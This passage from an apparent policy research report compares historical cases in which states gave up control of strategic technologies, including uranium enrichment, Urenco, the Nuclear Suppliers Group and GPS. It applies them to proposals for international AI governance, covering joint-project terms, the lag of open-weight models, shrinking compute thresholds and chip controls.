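The end of the Cold War helped make the sale possible, though nobody in the debate over it seems to have given that as a reason. The idea was older, since Nixon proposed a sale in 1969, when Soviet power was still growing. But the government went on making highly enriched uranium until 1992, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). Since then it has fuelled its naval reactors from stocks it had declared surplus. The end of the arms race left it with enough uranium to do without the plants for a while, so it could sell the business with less risk to the Navy.

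The evidence for diffusion and for outside competition is largely the same, because European and Soviet enrichers used what they had learned to take customers from the American plants. Their success explains the 1992 law that set up the American enrichment company but not the company's sale six years later, so diffusion and competition both count as enabling conditions.

Belief in private ownership was an enabling condition for a similar reason. It had existed for thirty years, under presidents of both parties, so it cannot explain the timing. The managers influenced the form of the sale and the amount of free uranium that came with it, but Congress had planned for a sale before the company had any managers.

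The budget is the remaining candidate for the trigger. If Clinton and the Republican Congress had fought over the deficit three years later, the sale would probably have come about three years later too. The objection is that the government sold the business in a year of surplus, when raising money was a political goal but money was no longer scarce. If a trigger requires a real shortage, this mark should be "enabling", and the row would then have no trigger.

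### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom

In all nine rows, control ended or shrank. Pairing three of these cases with arrangements where control lasted can help show whether the same pressures were present there too.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments agree on rules for exporting nuclear goods, is CoCom's closest surviving counterpart. Seven countries formed it in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using material that Canada and the United States said it had diverted from peaceful supplies (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). France's cooperation made the group possible, although France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014), France also helped limit the rules to the least that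 all members would accept. Under the rules published in 1978, members may not supply goods for any nuclear explosive and must show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Like CoCom, the group came under pressure from leaks and from competition among its own exporters. Most members did not require buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, so Argentina and Brazil gave lucrative contracts to the suppliers that asked least of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*. Most members also left dual-use goods uncontrolled, and Iraq and Pakistan bought such goods in Europe for their weapons programmes. The members could not settle their disagreements and stopped meeting after 1978. British officials had information about Pakistan's purchases as early as 1976, but with no forum for raising it, governments took several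 years to agree on improvised controls. In Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, a minister could point only to "informal discussions" in those years about whether to meet again. Under the ten-year rule for dead organizations, the group might well have counted as dead.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in The Hague in March 1991, for the first time in twelve years, and set up a working group on dual-use exports, as a British record in NonProArchive's *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023) shows. In 1992 they tightened the rules by adopting controls on dual-use goods. The group's own account, *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, attributes the controls to a clandestine weapons programme that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq, had built largely with such goods.

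Poitevin and Tudosia (2008) date the group's revival to that discovery, but the Hague meeting took place about two months before international inspectors began work in Iraq, so members probably already had reason to meet. The group's history also credits recommendations from a 1990 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors' findings explain the new rules better than they explain the meeting.

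Largely the same Western governments shortened CoCom's lists in 1990 and 1991 and lengthened their nuclear lists in 1992. Their exporters, budgets and views on free trade were the same in both cases. The danger differed, because the Soviet Union was collapsing while Iraq had shown that a smaller state could come close to a bomb unnoticed. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, and it supports the "trigger" mark for CoCom.

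The Nuclear Suppliers Group may also have lasted because it requires less of its members. CoCom let one government block another's sale, whereas the group leaves each licence to the exporting country. Its 48 current members take part voluntarily. Stewart, in a study of trade controls after the Cold War, argues that the reforms after Iraq were too limited to deal with the wider risks of nuclear trade, and that governments had practical and political reasons to prefer voluntary measures.

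The Nuclear Suppliers Group changes its rules only by consensus. The Carnegie Endowment thought that this requirement, together with the detail of the rules, might deter members from rolling them back, at least in the short term. But the United States wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, whose nuclear explosion had led to the group's creation, and in September 2008 the members agreed to an exemption. Control lasted overall, although the most powerful member got the exception it wanted.

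### Urenco and the American enrichment company

Urenco, one of the European enrichers that took customers from the American plants, also came close to a sale. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created the company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides by consensus.

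Urenco's centrifuge technology spread early, after A. Q. Khan stole the designs in the 1970s. Secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used them. In response, the governments guarded the technology more closely. In 2005 they agreed to put it under a separate company, half owned by Urenco and half by the French firm Areva, and four governments now oversee its secrets. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the enrichment plants as "black boxes" in which even the operating firms cannot see how the centrifuges work.

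The pressure to sell Urenco came from its owners. RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made their choice final. In April 2013 the British minister Michael Fallon told Parliament that the government did not keep shares in a company where the shareholding "does not deliver any policy objective" (Hansard, 2013). Britain also wanted to reduce its debt. The UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* placed the sale in the same strategy as the sales of Royal Mail and the student loan book.

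The Dutch government still preferred to keep its shares in 2012. But a British sale would end the two states' joint majority, one of the ways they controlled the company. *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (May 2013) announced that the Dutch would sell too, provided they could protect the public interest in non-proliferation, nuclear safety and supply. The government wanted the power to approve shareholders, strip them of their votes, dismiss directors and veto later sales. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the other owners and some would-be buyers thought nobody would want shares on those terms. A member of the Dutch governing coalition said she saw no reason to sell.

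After three years of talks, the governments agreed on a law that would let Britain sell its third of Urenco while the Netherlands kept its own. Sterling and Steitz reported in *Urenco restructuring collapses as German owners block deal* that the German utilities refused to sign because the terms ruled out a stock market listing. By then the Dutch had dropped their own plan to sell. Nuclear Engineering International later relayed a report that a Japanese state bank was preparing to bid for at least half the company with Centrus, the successor of the privatized American enricher, but no sale followed.

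In 2013 Britain had a budget motive, a government that believed in selling state firms, and willing buyers. It sold Royal Mail that October but failed to sell its stake in Urenco. The most obvious difference is that a Urenco sale needed the agreement of every shareholder and of the German government, while the American sale of 1998 needed only Congress and the President. When states share control, one reluctant partner can delay a sale for years.

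The veto only partly explains why Urenco was not sold, and luck played some part. The 2016 deal failed because two private owners wanted better terms for their own exit. Hibbs and Rengifo argued that a sale would hardly have weakened control of the technology, because governments guard the centrifuge secrets through a committee on which shareholders have no seat. Urenco might therefore have remained under pooled control even if sold. The United States also kept licensing authority over its enrichment company after selling it, but that authority was too blunt to keep the plants open.

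Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American supplies have since pushed Urenco towards more state ownership. In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to help restart production of reactor fuel for defence, which British submarines need. The International Panel on Fissile Materials explains that the Treaty of Almelo bars Urenco from making uranium for weapons but does not rule out fuel for naval reactors. The treaty also does not stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament about the request the same day and said that Britain's aim contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

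In November 2026, a new €4 billion item for stakes in energy companies appeared in Germany's draft budget. dpa-AFX's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Urenco-Anteil kaufen* (2026) relayed newspaper reports that Berlin meant to use the money to buy the third of Urenco held by Eon and RWE. The two utilities reportedly wanted to sell partly because Urenco was becoming more involved in military work. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Britain had asked Berlin to act and that American interest in the shares had hurried the decision. The German government has not confirmed these reports. If the purchase goes ahead, three governments will own all of Urenco, more than a decade after two of them announced that they would sell.

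### GPS and Landsat

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out where it is. The Pentagon began the programme in 1973, spent about $8 billion on it and declared it fully operational in 1995. By then civilians were using it too. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* cites an industry forecast that sales of commercial equipment would reach about $8.5 billion in 2000.

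Officials and outsiders considered whether to privatize GPS, as Reagan's administration had with Landsat. Congress ordered a study of how to manage and fund the system. The National Academies and a partner body had to answer, among other questions, whether users could pay for it and whether privatization was compatible with security. In 1997 the Reason Public Policy Institute, which campaigned for privatization, proposed taking GPS from the Air Force and turning it into a company funded by user fees, according to Nextgov's *Institute calls for privatizing GPS* (1997). The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* (1999) listed GPS among the federal enterprises to sell, at $7 billion, but gave no estimate of annual savings because no reliable one was available.

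The government had already decided otherwise. The White House's *1996 GPS Policy* (1996) promised the civilian signal to the whole world "free of direct user fees" and kept the system under the command of the President and the Defense Department. Clinton signed the law authorizing the uranium sale that same year, so the government made its GPS decision under the same pressures, from the budget fight and the belief in private ownership, that did so much to bring about the sale.

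Military need best explains the different outcome. The armed forces used GPS to find their troops and guide their weapons, so a private owner would have held something they could not do without. They relied far less on Landsat in 1985, and Congress took the system back soon after they came to value its pictures in the Gulf War.

GPS was also hard to turn into a business. A receiver only picks up the signal, so an owner who wanted payment would have had to scramble it or tax the equipment, whereas EOSAT could sell Landsat pictures one at a time. Receiver makers had good reason to prefer a free signal, so in this case commercial interests favoured continued state ownership.

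GPS is the weakest of the three cases of surviving state control for comparing causes. Nobody came close to selling it, and the decisions on it and on Landsat were more than a decade apart. The state also gave up some control, although it still owns the satellites. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability that a 1996 policy had promised to end. Ending it removed an easy way to give other users a worse service than its own forces.

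### What the pairs do to the table

| Cause | Trigger | Enabling | Absent | Contrary | Also present where control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion for privatization | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes: Urenco, GPS |
| Fading threat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Outside competitor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Yes: Russian enrichment, foreign navigation satellites |
| Shortage of money | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Yes: Urenco |
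| Diffusion | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | Yes: Urenco, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Capture | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | Not clearly |

Belief in markets was the most common of the six causes, playing a part in eight of the nine unwindings. Diffusion played a part in seven. Neither diffusion nor capture determined when any of the unwindings happened.

Belief in private ownership triggered more unwindings than any other cause, but it is a poor predictor of whether one will happen. Britain's ministers held this belief in 2013 but kept Urenco. Cato's list of federal enterprises to sell also included the Postal Service, the National Weather Service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, and all three are still public. Many politicians want to sell public assets but never get round to it or cannot get the votes.

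The dangers or military needs behind the three surviving arrangements were still present when people tried to change those arrangements, and in Urenco's case the dangers or needs grew. This fits the idea that governments keep what they need for their own security. But a growing threat does not guarantee that governments will keep control, since four of the nine unwindings came while the relevant danger was rising. In those four cases, officials believed, rightly or wrongly, that private firms or open sales would serve security at least as well.

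Three cases in which control survived are too few to prove much, and a different three might have produced a different last column in the table. Two of the three also involve nuclear technology, which governments may simply handle more carefully.

### How one cause leads to another

The table lists the causes separately, but several of them led to others. In satellites, the spread of know-how and cheaper equipment made private systems possible. Belief in competition then led the US government to legalize them. PanAmSat, one of the resulting companies, lobbied Congress for the terms that stripped Intelsat of its privileges in 2000. So the 1984 decision helped create the competition that triggered the 2001 privatization, although fibre cables would have hurt Intelsat in any case.

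Encryption followed a similar course, with different lobbyists. Foreign programs gave customers an alternative to weak American ones, and American firms, fearing for their sales, took their complaint to Congress and the courts. In both cases, diffusion was gradual and undermined control by creating groups that wanted the control to end.

Partial unwinding can also create a group with an interest in completing it. Once the government-owned enrichment company began work in 1993, it had a duty to plan for its sale and managers who stood to gain from one. When governments sold their telephone companies, Intelsat acquired private owners who wanted shares they could trade. Something like capture occurs in this way, but usually late, and the interests it serves often did not exist when the unwinding began.

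Some chains of causes lead back toward state control. EOSAT's prices drove away scientists who had used Landsat, and their complaints helped persuade Congress to reverse the sale. Urenco's move into military work, if the reports are right, is one reason its private owners want to leave, and their departure would bring in a state as an owner.

### Agreement and conflict with the statistics

The statistical studies and the case histories agree most about timing. In both, political deadlines seem to have mattered more than the size of the debt. They also agree fairly well about party. Eisenhower and Reagan taking office probably determined the timing for atomic power and Landsat. The studies find party differences less clear in the 1990s, when a Democratic president sold the uranium business and pressed for Intelsat's privatization.

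The privatization studies and the nine cases conflict over money. Public debt made a sale considerably more likely in the rich countries of one large sample, yet money is a trigger in only one row of the table, and a doubtful one. Part of the explanation is that the studies' samples consist mostly of ordinary companies and leave out the United States, which alone decided six of the nine unwindings. The studies also count transfers of a public operation to a newly private company, and only four of the unwindings were of that kind. Urenco suggests another possibility, that debt may make governments want to sell strategic assets about as often as other assets, but they complete fewer of those sales.

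Debre and Dijkstra found that rival organizations had no significant effect on whether an organization died, yet competitors triggered the end of both satellite organizations in the table, Intelsat and Inmarsat. The two results are compatible because the study's count of deaths left out organizations with successors, and both of these had one. Competition seems to push organizations with assets into a new form more often than it eliminates them.

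### How much rests on the doubtful cells

The two best-supported triggers in the table are the end of the First World War and the end of the Soviet Union. Each has a clear date, and governments gave up control within about two and a half years of it. For Landsat, the change of president is nearly as well supported.

The trigger for the 1954 opening of atomic power is much less clear. Eisenhower's party believed in private enterprise, but Congress also worried that the Soviet Union and Britain would build power reactors first. If that worry set the date, the trigger was an outside competitor. The trigger for the 1984 Intelsat decision is also uncertain. Orion had no satellite, so the table doesn't count it as a competitor, but its application forced Washington to decide. If would-be rivals count, that trigger changes too. With both changes, outside competitors would be the trigger in four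 cases and the fashion for privatization in only one, which reverses their order.

The encryption row has no trigger. Software firms pushed first and got most of what they wanted. Capture is marked "absent" because Carpenter and Moss require that policy move away from the public interest, and the record does not show that it did. If successful lobbying were enough, capture would count as a trigger for the first time. Someone who thinks gradual pressure can be a trigger might choose diffusion for this row instead.

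The rows are not independent either. Intelsat appears twice, and Inmarsat was a similar body with many of the same member governments. If the three satellite rows count as one case, competition and the belief in it triggered only one large release of control, and the fading of a threat, which recurs across two separate wars, ties for first with the fashion for privatization. Diffusion's rank changes least. It is in the background of most of these histories, but it decided when control ended only in the encryption case, and only on a generous reading.

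## AI: would diffusion and outside rivals break an arrangement?

Diffusion played a part in seven of the nine unwindings but determined the timing of at most one. AI could differ. People can copy a trained model as easily as encryption software, but very few factories make the chips that developers need to train one. How long an arrangement lasted would therefore depend partly on whether governments tried to control the models or the chips.

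### Forms an AI arrangement could take

The most detailed plan for a joint project takes Intelsat as its model. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant thinking tasks. Others had looked to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, but MacAskill and Hadshar preferred Intelsat because they expected AGI, like communications satellites, to have mainly commercial uses. They also admired how quickly the United States reached agreement in 1964, by negotiating with a few allies and postponing the hardest questions.

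They concentrated on Intelsat's early years and did not propose terms. MacAskill drafted some in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), while saying he was sure that many of the details were wrong:

- **Founders.** The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would join with four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
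- **Shares and votes.** The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that comply with the rules, and 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote.
- **Decisions.** Most would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.
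- **Outside training.** Members would need the body's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic).
- **Safeguards.** Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founder could shut them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.
- **Outsiders.** Countries that gave up frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, would get access to some models and a share of the profits. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

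Two of the terms could affect how long the project stays under pooled control. Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States lost much of its voting power when Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreement. The list of major decisions also includes whether to pass the project's intellectual property to a private company, so the draft contains a route to privatization.

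A single government could instead take over the AI laboratories in its country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would bring the leading American laboratories into one government project. Some of them belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, so buying them would be very expensive. A government could get much of the same control over private laboratories through licences, security rules and tests. Governments could also sign a treaty limiting the computing power that anyone may use for training, with or without a joint project.

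By December 2026 no government had founded a joint project, taken over a leading laboratory or signed a treaty limiting computing power. Governments directed AI development only in part. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, though it had loosened some of the rules, and had taken a stake in the chip maker Intel. European Union law put extra duties on developers who train with more than 10^25 operations but did not forbid such training. British and American government institutes jointly tested a Chinese model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but they had no power to stop its developer from releasing it.

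### How far open models trail the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such a release is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies.

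Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a newer Chinese model, in July. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

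| Who measured | When | Open-weight models | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | The best available | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
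| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. GLM-5.2 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics tests. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on published tests, deliberately or not, so estimates based mainly on those tests probably understate the lag.

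The measurements also differ on the trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. AISI added that it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

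Some open models may have improved faster because their developers trained them on the answers of better, closed models, a practice called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim is unproven. If distillation matters, a joint project that kept its best models off the market would have a longer lead than these figures suggest, because rivals could not train on those models' answers.

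Developers can also stop publishing weights. The research firm RedMonk has described several moves in that direction, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese news report. Meta now keeps its newest models closed, and the Chinese firms Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences on their largest ones. Companies are also taking longer to release a model's weights after announcing it. But a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports developers of open models, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

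### What a limit on computing power would have to do

Suppose a treaty banned training AI models with more than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that level, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, so the treaty's limit would have to fall as fast as the computing needed in order to keep covering equally capable models.

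If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the limit after *t* years must be 10^26 / r^t. Over two years, the limit must fall by a factor of 9 if *r* is 3, and by a factor of 36 if *r* is 6.

| Years after the treaty | Limit if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Limit if it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
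| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

If governments left the numerical limit unchanged for two years, it would in effect loosen by a factor of 9 to 36, without a decision, a set date or a triggering event.

Lowering an AI treaty's limit on training compute would bring in many more developers. Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. A limit of 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^25 would have missed all eight, while 2.8 × 10^24 would have caught them all. American officials raised the limit on encryption keys step by step as complaints mounted. Officials enforcing an AI treaty would have to lower their limit every year or so, and each time more companies would have a reason to object.

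Nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough to set such a schedule. The only way to estimate it is to compare models of similar ability from different times, and the results vary widely. By Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025, with about one-86th of the computing. If efficiency explained the whole difference, it would be improving by a factor of more than 3,000 a year, which is absurd. The computing estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, xAI may have spent much of its computing on things the index does not measure, and Moonshot had more published methods to learn from. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5, which scored about two points higher, gives a factor of 11 in under six months, but the computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative too.

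The error also grows with time. After five years, limits based on rates of 3 and 6 times a year differ by a factor of 32, so a body that chose the wrong rate would either restrict many harmless models or miss the dangerous ones. The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. A distilled model can need far less training than the model it imitates, and developers can improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question.

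MacAskill's draft would let the joint body change its limit as methods improve. The draft's list of major decisions does not include the limit, so the United States could apparently change it with its own 52% of the vote. That would avoid the paralysis that CoCom's vetoes caused, but it would also let one government loosen the main restriction whenever its own companies complained.

### Rivals outside the arrangement

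A joint AI project would have working rivals from its first day, unlike Intelsat, whose first American challengers had no satellites. Nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to @IT. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of company usage on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap alternatives, so the share across all businesses may be much lower.

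These rivals would weaken the project's hold on non-members, as Lipscy's theory predicts. Under MacAskill's draft, the project would offer outsiders access to models and a share of profits, and threaten to exclude those that refuse. But RedMonk's analysts argue that customers want a good-enough model more than the best one, and they think open-weight models became good enough between April and July 2026. If so, a government that mainly wants AI for offices and factories would lose little by staying outside, as long as it could still buy chips.

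A lag of a few months matters more for security. AISI treats it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A government that feared cyberattack might therefore value membership for a lead that would matter little to an ordinary business.

China's role is the hardest question for the proposal. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept that. He would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the project's strongest means of pressure would depend on a government with no founding vote.

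The history of Intelsat suggests that a hostile foreign rival may be less dangerous than a domestic one. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. The rivals that weakened Intelsat's legal position were American companies that Washington had licensed. Under MacAskill's draft, the project would hire one or more companies to build its models, and members would stop others from training frontier models. A laboratory that lost the contract would have the same motive as Orion, the first company to challenge Intelsat, and much more money and expertise. The safeguards against American defection, such as the shared power to shut down data centres, protect the project's own models but would not stop Washington from letting a second American company train a rival.

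Theft could end a lead faster than competition could. Pakistan still had to build the machines and the plants after A. Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs, but anyone who stole a model's weights would have a working system almost at once and could run it on rented computers. CAISI ran its copy of GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. MacAskill concedes that secrets may be harder to keep in a project with more countries. The harm has some limits, because the thieves would not gain the chips and staff to train the next model, just as the Soviet Union could not keep up by stealing machines.

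### RAND's four comparisons

In a 2024 study for RAND, Vermeer looked for the earlier technology that AI most resembles, as a guide to how governments could control AI. He compared four technologies on the characteristics that seemed to matter most for control.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
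| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He left AI out of the table and described three possible futures for it. If AI proves dangerous and expensive to build, and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, an arrangement like the one for nuclear technology could work. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only ten did, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. The United States handed its backbone network to private operators in 1995. One drawback of giving up control was that those who set Internet standards later refused an American request to make lawful interception easier.

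In the third future, AI is dangerous but cheap to build. Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls in that case, and against any plan that depends on restricting software or model weights. He suggests genetic engineering as a model instead. In the 1970s biologists around the world observed a voluntary pause on some experiments until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules. They were a small group with a narrow technical problem. In 2023 campaigners published a letter calling for a pause in AI training, but developers ignored it, including many who had signed it.

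Vermeer's comparison covers technologies that influential people were already proposing as models, which is a reasonable way to inform a debate but not a way to find the closest match. It leaves out satellites, which MacAskill and Hadshar think fit AI's commercial character better than reactors do. The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering reflects policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer notes that the threat has changed since. He repeats a warning that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half, and he draws no firm conclusion.

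A more serious difficulty is that AI in 2026 fits two of his futures at once. Training a frontier model is expensive and requires equipment that governments can find, as in the nuclear case, but running a published model requires only rented computers, which is closer to the encryption case. His table has one answer per technology on barriers to entry, but AI needs separate answers for building a model and using one.

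His warning about encryption has held up better. He advised governments to avoid controls that set national security against their own industry. In late July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT.

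### Chips and copies

Those who think AI is easier to control than encryption point to the supply of chips. A programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. MacAskill and Hadshar describe the chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, as currently irreplaceable. The cost of competing also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 was released in March 2023.

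US allies could lose this bargaining power if the United States builds its own supply chain or already owns enough chips. Vermeer adds that controls on equipment would fail if developers could eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

Others point to how quickly rivals catch up in AI. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for over a decade, and the United States did not decide to license rivals until twenty years after Intelsat was founded. Open-weight developers have recently needed three to eight months to match a closed model. Chinese laboratories have kept up this pace while American export controls restricted their access to the best chips. The controls may have slowed them, but nobody can observe how fast they would have gone otherwise.

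Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different stages. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models but can do little about a model whose weights somebody has already published. The chip argument therefore supports an arrangement meant to secure a lead more than one meant to keep an ability from everyone else permanently.

MacAskill suggests that the joint project train models with 3 or 10 times as much computing as anyone would otherwise use. Rivals who kept their computing the same and improved only their efficiency would take 2.1 years to match a run 10 times larger if efficiency tripled each year, or 1.3 years if it rose sixfold. They would match a run 3 times larger in one year or about seven months, respectively. Rivals would also buy more chips, so the lead would be shorter unless export controls held.

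A lead of that size might be enough for MacAskill's main purpose, which is to let the project slow down at dangerous moments, though it would be useless for a permanent ban. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Members would have to use that time before outsiders caught up, and after that they would need another reason to stay together.

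## AI: money, politics, insiders and the sense of danger

Even with a secure lead, governments could give up state or pooled control of AI because they run short of money, voters elect people who prefer private owners, firms win over the officials who oversee them, or the public stops being afraid. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on all four reasons.

### What a public project would cost

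Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a February estimate that the US government had committed about $10 billion to its stakes in companies, most of it to Intel, or about as much as the four firms planned to spend every five days.

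A joint project could cost much less, because many of those data centres serve ordinary customers. The table shows what the founders would owe each year if they paid in proportion to their shares in MacAskill's draft.

| Project's budget as a share of the four firms' plans | Total | United States | Other eight founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36 billion | $19 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $73 billion | $38 billion | $11 billion |
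| 25% | $181 billion | $94 billion | $27 billion |

NASA costs about $25 billion a year, so even the middle row would be a very large science programme, though it would equal only a small part of the American defence budget. Legislators would probably pay for the project if they saw it as defence, and they might stop if they came to see it as industrial policy. Costs that rise by three-quarters in a year would also mean that members had to keep asking their finance ministries for more money. Intelsat's managers had trouble getting new capital from signatories that were earning good returns.

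A treaty limit or a licensing law would largely escape this pressure.

### Keeping the income or selling the asset

A government that owned part of the AI industry might earn a great deal from it. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a one-time tax that would take half the stock of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that the resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year, and that the bill had almost no chance of passing.

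Sanders wanted the public to keep the shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill bars the fund from selling them and lets Congress spend 5% of their average value each year, enough for about $1,000 per person. People who received such a payment would have a strong reason to defend the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982, and politicians there find cuts hard to justify.

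But 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and Sanders said this would come from shareholder dividends. He also acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. If the firms did not pay those dividends, a later Congress would have to stop the payments, find the money elsewhere or repeal the ban on sales.

High share prices could also tempt a government to sell. The US government paid up to $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, and in an October interview with Time magazine President Donald Trump put the gain at $60 billion, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. When the government sold its uranium business, GAO valued the company more highly than private investors did. With AI, investors may be more optimistic than budget officials and so value a government's holdings more highly, which would make a sale look like a good deal for taxpayers.

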